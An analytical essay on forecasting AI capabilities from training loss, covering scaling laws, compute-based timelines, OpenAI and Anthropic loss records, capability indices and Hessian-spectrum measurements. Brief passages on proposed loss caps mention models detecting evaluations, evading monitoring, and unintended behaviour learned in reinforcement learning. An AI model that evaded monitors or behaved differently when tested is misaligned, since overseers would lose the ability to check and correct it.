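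Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a bound that does hold. If the total evidence in a task is K nats, the model's success rate can differ from the human one by at most the square root of K/2. To guarantee a difference of no more than 10 percentage points, K must be at most 0.02 nats, which is 1/230 of the 4.6 nats that the reader needs. Most models would do better than this worst case, but the method loses the guarantee that made it attractive. The slowdown weakens the method further, because a wrong step in a proof is still wrong if the referees overlook it.

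The length of a text is also a poor measure of the work behind it. Epoch AI based the required length on scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, but a paper of that length may report a year of experiments. Nobody can predict the results of those experiments from the preceding text, so a perfect imitator would invent results with the same probabilities as in real papers. No statistical test could distinguish its papers from real ones, but their findings would be worthless. Text is stronger evidence of ability for proofs and programs, because the reader can check the work on the page.

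Barnett and Besiroglu present their compute estimate as an upper bound because they treat writing text that passes for human as sufficient for ability but not necessary. A Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to recognise by its moves. Likewise, a useful scientific model doesn't have to reproduce people's typing errors and favourite phrases, although these affect its loss as much as anything else does. Developers may also find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Epoch AI calls the bound soft and moves the estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, reducing the distance in orders of magnitude to five-sevenths of its original size, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. The size of this correction is a judgement. If passing for human at the chosen length does not imply ability, the true requirement could lie above the bound.

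### From compute to a date

Forecasters turn required compute into a date by projecting *effective compute*, the product of spending on a training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss or score.

Epoch AI's model starts with an estimated cost of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If transformative AI takes 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, effective compute has to grow by 6.6 orders of magnitude. It reaches 10^32 FLOP in late 2029 if it grows tenfold a year, and around 2035 if it grows 3.6-fold a year.

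The model draws each growth rate from a distribution, slows spending as it approaches a cap set as a share of world output, and limits the total gain from algorithms. Its median arrival date for transformative AI is 2029, with an 80 percent range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presents this as what the trends imply, not as its overall view. The main text assumes that spending grows by 146 to 246 percent a year, while the appendix still has an older estimate centred on 63 percent. The choice makes a large difference, since a thousandfold increase in spending takes about 6 years at the middle of the first range and 14 years at 63 percent.

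Algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest part of Cotra's forecast, which had a median of about 2050. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise for it directly, and assumed a halving every two to three years. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent the least time on this component.

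*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses an analysis by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with later data. Cotra was roughly right about growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar. But algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold, and training runs also became longer. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual rate. With the corrected rates, Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

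Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. The corrected date has not yet been tested, and it matches current opinion partly because both are influenced by the same recent data. Still, the loss curve contributed little to the date, since algorithmic progress changes the training method that the curve describes.

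### Which claims can turn out to be false

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that people who expect progress from scale often combine two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. Researchers can refute it by training larger models and finding that the loss stops falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. If these abilities are by definition unpredictable, nobody has to say which will appear or when, and no result could count against the claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable but uninteresting without a connection to abilities, and that the strong one is not falsifiable "in its current guise".

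Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure abilities in machines. People who do well on one kind of reasoning problem tend to do well on others, which suggests that the problems measure something in common. Language models' results do not show this pattern, so a model's high score on an IQ test lacks this support. They therefore ask for a theory of which abilities to expect at which scale, and for researchers to register their predictions before training the models.

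Their distinction is useful, but the weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. A forecaster can explain a flattening curve by raising the estimate of the irreducible loss, so the hypothesis can be clearly tested only if the forecaster fixes that estimate in advance. The strong hypothesis becomes falsifiable once a forecaster names an ability and a level of compute, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems.

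By this standard, Finnveden's forecast does well. It gives a score for each category at each loss, and PaLM's scores could have missed those curves. The Direct Approach is harder to test because it gives an upper bound, which an early arrival of transformative AI would not contradict, and a late arrival could be due to slow spending. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the method, and suggested applying it to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that developers needed is known.

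### Extrapolating abilities directly

Forecasters can avoid using loss by extending a trend in the ability itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, such as 80 percent. A forecaster plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and extends the line. The trend already includes the effects of spending, algorithms and post-training, so the forecaster doesn't need a separate assumption about each.

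A threshold is still necessary, but mistakes in choosing it shift the forecast date less. Alexander reports one group's guess that AI could seriously begin to improve itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. If horizons double every four to eight months, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by about one to two years. In the Direct Approach, a tenfold error in the required length changes the required compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude, which would take more than six years to cover even at the recent growth rate of effective compute.

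Trends in directly measured capability can also change slope. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models reason at length before answering. No one could have predicted this from a base model's loss curve or from a straight line through the earlier horizons.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the preceding 18 months. Many came from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

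| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
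| First solution by AI of an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for the time horizon was six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked on track in October. Todd's forecasts for test scores were much too low, even though Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underrated small gains at low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

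These results do not test loss extrapolation, since none of the forecasts came from a loss curve. The misses are also not independent, and count as closer to one miss than five, because the same acceleration affected nearly all of them. If progress had returned to the older trend, the same cautious forecasts would have looked wise.

Some forecasters instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. Todd considers the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and found the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic.

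## What the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

A more direct test of loss as a guide to ability became possible in late 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Each record covers frontier models trained with different recipes, so the points do not lie on a single scaling law. The records can still show whether models with lower losses were more capable, and whether abilities improved faster when losses fell faster.

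### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that Pachocki did not name. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. These values are not comparable with the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as the irreducible loss of their text, because code is more predictable than prose.

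Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. A program can compress text by giving likely tokens shorter codes. With ideal codes, the average code length in bits is the loss in nats divided by ln 2. The table converts Pachocki's figures, assuming they are in nats. The last column, e^(−loss), is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

| | Loss (nats per token) | Code length (bits per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
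|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model with the mathematical results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki thinks intelligence comes from training a better compressor, and that developers' many other methods mostly harness it. On that basis, Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki also thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

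The forecast is part of a case for "common limits", under which developers would commit to staying above a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering, called its chain of thought. As loss falls, Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well and models to detect more often that someone is testing them. Like a capability forecast, a common limit needs a dependable relation between loss and what models can do.

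### A plateau, then a steep fall

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted against release date. They excluded an unreleased internal model from the fit. The first line falls by 0.022 nats a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 nats a year, 7.1 times as fast. It drops by about 0.12 nats between February and November 2026, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

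The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain because the steep part covers less than a year. METR, where Cotra and Denain work, now gives a range of about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The first line also fits the period before 2026 poorly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 nats, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 nats a year. After that, OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

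At the end of 2025, a forecaster might have started from a loss of about 0.90 and assumed it would keep falling by 0.022 a year. The forecaster would then have predicted that the loss would reach 0.76 in 2032, about six years later than it did.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code with high accuracy, but it extrapolated from smaller models trained with the same methods. A similar forecast of the compute needed to reach the 0.68 to 0.70 window would require the irreducible loss of the test code. As an illustration, if the compute exponent implied by the Chinchilla formula applied to this code, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 8 times the compute with an irreducible loss of 0.50, 42 times with 0.60 and 730 times with 0.65.

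### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but Kaplan objects that it doesn't capture the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can greatly improve the model's performance without changing the base model's loss.

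Kaplan supports this with scores from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI adds Anthropic's own tests to Epoch AI's public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. The figures here come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
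| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with smaller differences. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal losses on Anthropic's test data and score 130, 133 and 140.

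The table also gives some support for using loss to predict scores. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss, by 0.028 nats, scored 10 points higher. At that rate, matching the gain from GPT-4o to o1 would take a fall in loss of 0.043 nats, or two years of progress at OpenAI's old pace. Two models give only a rough rate, but the comparison suggests that loss ranks models sensibly when their later training is similar and fails to when it differs.

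Pachocki addresses reasoning in the post, noting that writing out a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity. The disagreement is about where new abilities come from. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining has already put into a model, then loss limits what later training can achieve, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 came from abilities that pretraining had already produced. If reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities, there may be no such limit. Kaplan's table can't settle this, because it shows that the gains were large but not whether they would have run out.

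### Two accelerations, two years apart

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that several changes coincided, including more computation spent on each answer, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. One of the four metrics it examines, based on the WeirdML V2 test, did not accelerate. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such conditions.

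*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. Some observers attribute this second change to coding agents that help develop AI. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, as at OpenAI, but later, and points out that each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

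OpenAI's scores accelerated while its loss was on the plateau, where the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002 nats. In 2026, loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no break at that time in Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). A forecaster using only loss would have missed the first acceleration and expected a second one that the indices do not show.

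The size of the mismatch depends on how many points a given fall in loss should add. At the rate of points gained per nat between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a decline of 0.156 nats a year would add about 55 points annually. Epoch AI's trend for leading models since reasoning models appeared is 16.6 points a year on its own scale.

The units might explain part of this. A point on a capability index, or a hundredth of a nat, may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on its scale. Loss could fall faster while scores rose at a constant rate if each further hundredth of a nat raised the score by fewer points. But GPT-4o and o1 have different scores at the same loss, which no change of units can explain, so some factor besides loss must also affect scores.

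### Why loss fell so fast

The simplest explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss is that several years of delayed progress arrived at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it had solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and use computing power that earlier models had left idle. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for another large training run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

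gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well, though much of it rests on inference from public remarks. It also changes the forecast. If the fall in 2026 was partly catching up, its slope overstates the pace that OpenAI can keep up. Spread evenly over the three and a half years or so since GPT-4, the decline to 0.76 is about 0.04 nats a year. The table shows how long each rate would take to reach Pachocki's window from 0.76.

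| Assumed decline | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.042 a year (average since GPT-4) | 17 months | 23 months |
| 0.022 a year (METR's first line) | 33 months | 44 months |

The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, which Mowshowitz reports but doubts. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, but it tests all the models on the same sample, so some of the chance error cancels in comparisons between them. The sample is code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. This could lower their loss on the sample without an equal improvement elsewhere.

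Tokenizer changes could also distort the record. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total loss. If the new tokenizer produced just 2 percent fewer tokens, an equally good predictor would have a loss of 0.929 instead of 0.91. That difference is three times the recorded improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so the tokenizer change could account for part of the plateau. It can't explain the break in 2026, which came two years later.

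Anthropic's record makes a pure artefact less likely. The series runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The speed-up may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind in pretraining would have less catching up to do. Each company tests on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

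Anthropic's last model is also evidence that loss is a guide to ability. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its AECI score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

More compute cannot be the whole reason for such gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. That limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Under the Chinchilla formula, doubling compute removes only about a tenth of the reducible loss. The rest of the gains would have to come from better data and methods, which a scaling law fitted to an older training recipe does not cover.

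### Why the indices did not follow

None of this explains why the indices did not reflect the fall in loss. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that a model can improve on benchmarks by getting better at this while its base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The performance of OpenAI's models may have depended on base-model loss and token use in proportions that changed over time.

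Suppose OpenAI's scores rose by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 13 points could have come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from a better base model. In the second, 2 could have come from reasoning and 13 from the base model. The index would rise in a straight line through both years, but loss would barely fall in the first year and would drop in the second.

As the example shows, the hypothesis requires gains from reasoning to shrink just as gains from pretraining grow, and by a similar amount. This could be chance, or a company might have moved staff and compute from reasoning to pretraining. There is also an older argument for expecting gains from reasoning to slow down. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online discussion, suggests that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale, and treats the resulting acceleration as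 a one-time effect that would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year if the acceleration stopped soon.

Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis by giving old and new models the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the models of 2026 should stand out much more than they do on the indices.

The indices may also have missed a real break. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the best models already solve most of an index's tasks, or if too few tasks are hard enough to separate them, a sudden improvement will hardly raise their scores. In that case, the break would be missing because of weak benchmarks, and loss would be the better guide to capabilities.

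### Separating loss from later progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. The data cover 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its own release date. Together, these account for 90 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

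At a fixed log-perplexity, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52 percent as fast as the best downloadable models of the period improved, which was 13.3 points a year. Epoch AI's comparable trend for leading models of all kinds is 16.6 points a year.

Ivanov avoided several weaknesses of the company records. The log-perplexities do not depend on the tokenizer, and all the test text is newer than the models' training data. Ivanov used nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material, and got about the same result with each group. This weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for these models. OpenAI's models may behave differently, and OpenAI's sample comes from a single private codebase.

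The high R² is encouraging for forecasters, but it depends on knowing each model's release date as well as its loss. The date is only a proxy for everything else that improved, such as post-training, so predicting a score two years ahead requires extrapolating that progress as well as the loss. The regression also begins in 2025, after reasoning models arrived, so it includes no jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1. With 19 models over 18 months, a formula can fit well without being reliable outside that period. When Ivanov restricted the data to one developer, for instance, the estimate could change more, although 52 percent stayed within the error margins.

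Ivanov concludes that Pachocki's proposed cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the results apply to the leading companies. Ivanov calls that condition far from certain, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

### Loss as a limit

Today's relation between loss and ability might not hold under a cap based on loss. Developers now want a low loss because it helps them build better models, but under a cap they would want the loss to look high. Kaplan warns that changes in training could raise the measured loss while barely reducing ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

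Differences between tokenizers can distort comparisons of loss per token even when nobody cheats. Suppose two models have a total loss of 100 nats on the same passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make its models look closer to the threshold. OpenAI employees replied that it would be easy to adjust for this and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this bias.

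Kaplan is also concerned that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where models may learn behaviour that their developers do not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. GPT-4.5 would also reach a cap before o3, even though o3 has the higher capability score. Kaplan recommends tracking loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

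### Which abilities at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" (quoted by Mowshowitz). This objection is partly unfair because OpenAI had kept the axis private, so outsiders could not have made predictions about it. Forecasters have also had some success with other measures. Finnveden used loss to extrapolate test scores in 2020, and OpenAI used smaller models to predict most of GPT-4's results on programming problems.

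Those forecasts concerned abilities that existing models already had to some degree. Nobody has published a forecast made in advance that a model would produce major mathematics at a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code. Pachocki connected the loss to the mathematics after the fact, and one case is not enough to separate the contribution of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. With 2023 post-training, the same base model might have proved nothing of interest. OpenAI's researchers did have access to the axis, so an internal prediction made before the event would be a strong reply to Yudkowsky.

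Pachocki writes of the abilities expected at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. This is a reasonable warning, because unknown abilities are a good reason to prepare more careful tests. As a forecast, it resembles the strong scaling hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin criticised. Almost any impressive result from a model in that range would count as a success, and if none appeared, one could still suppose that the tests had missed it.

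## What would have to be measured about the modes

If learning modes cause the power law, a forecaster who knew the slow modes could predict how far the loss will fall and what the model will learn along the way. The loss curve does not identify them, because very different spectra fit it equally well. A sound forecast would need five other measurements:

1. How many modes there are at each slow rate. This determines when further progress can come.
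2. How much loss those modes carry, which determines how large the progress will be.
3. Whether the modes stay fixed while the network learns new features. If they change, today's spectrum describes a different model from the one in the forecast.
4. Where model size and data cut the spectrum off.
5. Which modes a given capability depends on. Without this, even a perfect spectrum predicts only the loss.

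Researchers have made parts of these measurements, mostly on small models.

### How little the slow modes have done so far

Suppose a run has lasted for a time T. If a mode has a rate of 1/(10T), its loss has fallen by 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent, and will have fallen by 63 percent by 10T. If the rate is 1/(100T), the loss has fallen by only 1 percent and will have fallen by 63 percent by 100T. A forecast for a run ten times as long therefore depends on modes whose loss has fallen by about 10 percent so far, and a forecast for a run 100 times as long depends on modes whose loss has fallen by about 1 percent.

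If the reducible loss falls as t^(−0.3), about two-thirds of the drop in loss between T and 10T comes from modes with rates between 1/(10T) and 1/T. Slower and faster modes contribute about a sixth each.

Slow modes leave only tiny traces in the loss. A group of modes that accounts for 0.01 nats of loss and decays at a rate of 1/(100T) has lowered the loss by 0.0001 nats at time T. Luo and colleagues found ten times as much variation between runs that differed only in their random seeds. Measuring curvature offers a way around this problem. In the quadratic model, a mode's curvature sets its rate from the beginning, so a researcher could detect a slow mode long before it visibly affects the loss.

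### Networks with fixed features

The measurement is most complete for very wide networks, whose features barely change during training. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021) studied the neural tangent kernel of such networks in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*. The kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenvalues set the rates of the modes. Splitting the network's initial error along the eigenvectors gives the loss in each mode.

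If the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−ν) and the loss in all modes from the n-th onwards is proportional to n^(−κ), the total loss falls as t^(−κ/ν). This is the exponent (a−1)/b, with b = ν and a − 1 = κ. Velikanov and Yarotsky also derived ν and κ from the problem itself. For inputs with d dimensions and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, ν is 1 + 1/d. κ is 1/d if the network has to learn a region with a sharp boundary, and 3/d if it has to learn the smoother output of another random network.

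They checked this on networks with 3,000 hidden units, using 10,000 data points in two or four dimensions. The eigenvalues, the loss in the modes and the loss curves all had the predicted slopes. In two dimensions both learning problems have the same rates, but the loss exponent is 1/3 for the region and 1 for the smoother target. Ten times as much training leaves 46 percent of the loss for the region and 10 percent for the smoother target. So knowing the rates is of little use without knowing the loss at each rate.

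Nobody knows a suitable d for text, so a forecaster would have to compute the spectrum from data, as Bordelon and Pehlevan did for images. In one of their tests, a model with 4,000 random features learned to tell handwritten eights from nines, and the theory matched its loss curve, including the effect of gradient noise. But a kernel computed on 10,000 examples has at most 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and a training run on trillions of tokens may depend on modes that a sample of that size can't capture.

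### Measuring curvature in a language model

A model with 168 million parameters has a Hessian with about 28 quadrillion entries, far too many to store. Researchers can still estimate its eigenvalues with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which works without storing the matrix. The method starts with a random direction in parameter space and measures how the gradient changes along it, which amounts to multiplying the Hessian by that direction. It then removes the part of the result that overlaps with earlier directions and repeats the process with what remains. After m rounds, it gives m representative eigenvalues, with estimates of how many true eigenvalues each one stands for.

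The number of rounds, or depth, determines how much of the slow tail is visible. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a depth of m resolves eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. The table applies this rule to three studies. *Slowest visible decay* is the number of steps the slowest visible mode's loss takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting value, assuming gradient descent with the largest stable step size. *HessFormer* (2025) measured a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) measured an open model from OpenAI.

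| Study | Parameters | Depth | Smallest visible eigenvalue, relative to the largest | Slowest visible decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HessFormer* | 70 billion | 10 | 1/100 | 25 steps |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 | 25 steps |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,400,000 | 360,000 steps |

The spectra of the two large models therefore contain almost none of the information a forecaster needs. A 100,000-step run extended 100-fold depends on modes that take about ten million steps to decay. By the same rule, detecting them would require a depth of about 6,300.

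The main obstacle is the memory needed to correct rounding errors, which gradually make the directions overlap again and produce false copies of eigenvalues. *HessFormer* could not go beyond ten rounds for this reason. Meterez and colleagues avoided this by storing all 1,200 directions and repeatedly correcting each new one against them, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 processors. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same depth would take more than 300 terabytes. Storing the directions at half precision would halve that. Granziol and Juarev found half precision accurate enough for the largest eigenvalues of a small model, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a different half-precision format.

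The layers interact too strongly to be analysed separately, although doing so would save memory. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model by comparing the full Hessian's effect on a random direction with the effect of each layer's own block. Using only the blocks gave an average error of 94 percent of the true result. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the two results pointed in practically unrelated directions.

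Computation is less of an obstacle, at least for large models. Each round of Granziol and Juarev's method takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations on the same text. With 1,200 rounds on 10 million tokens each, as Meterez and colleagues used, one spectrum would take as much computation as training on 24 billion tokens. That is eight times the number of tokens used to train Meterez and colleagues' small model, but less than 2 percent of the number used to train Chinchilla.

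### A spectrum that does not fit the theory

Meterez and colleagues trained their model on 3 billion tokens of web text with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. For the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum has two parts. The first consists of about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), and their eigenvectors lie mostly in the output layer. The second consists of the remaining eigenvalues, which fall roughly as a power of their rank. The exponent b is about 0.65 for the full Hessian and 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation that treats the network as linear near its current parameters.

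From about the 100,000th eigenvalue to the ten-millionth, the Gauss-Newton tail had the same shape for all three batch sizes, whether or not the measurement included the effect of the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. A forecaster could therefore hope to measure the tail once and reuse it, but more than 90 percent of the modes lie beyond this range.

They also measured how much each mode contributes to the reducible loss. In the one-parameter model, the slope of the loss is g = λ(w − w*), so the reducible loss ½λ(w − w*)² equals g²/(2λ). The same formula gives the loss along each eigenvector of a larger model, where g is the component of the gradient in that direction. These values come from a second Lanczos calculation that starts from the gradient instead of a random direction.

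At the end of training, the loss per mode fell as rank to the power −a, with a between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian. The usual derivation of the power law requires a to be greater than 1. Otherwise, the total loss depends strongly on the number of modes. With a = 0.15, the slowest nine-tenths of the modes hold 86 percent of the loss, compared with less than 2 percent in the earlier example with 10,000 modes and a = 1.5.

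If the modes were fixed, then with so much loss at the slow end, the total loss would fall slowly for a long time and then exponentially once training reached the slowest modes. It would not follow a lasting power law. Meterez and colleagues fitted power laws to their runs and found exponents close to 1 in nearly all of them. Theory predicts this value when the remaining error comes from gradient noise, so the mode spectrum may have had little effect on the shape of the curve.

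The result is a serious problem for the simplest account of scaling, but it comes from one architecture at one model size. It was also measured after training had removed loss from the faster modes, which makes the distribution look flatter than it was at the start. The two matrices give different exponents, and both estimates required heavy smoothing. Repeating the measurement at several model sizes and much earlier in training would show whether *a* really is below 1.

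### Do the modes stay fixed?

Meterez and colleagues tested this directly. They saved the model after every tenth of training and replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation around that point, which freezes the modes. They then trained on the approximation for another tenth of the original token budget, with the same optimiser and learning rates, and compared the result with real training. The table shows how long the predicted fall in loss stayed within 10 percent of the true fall, as a percentage of the whole budget. The maximum is 10 because each run on the approximation lasted a tenth of the budget.

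| Training completed | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
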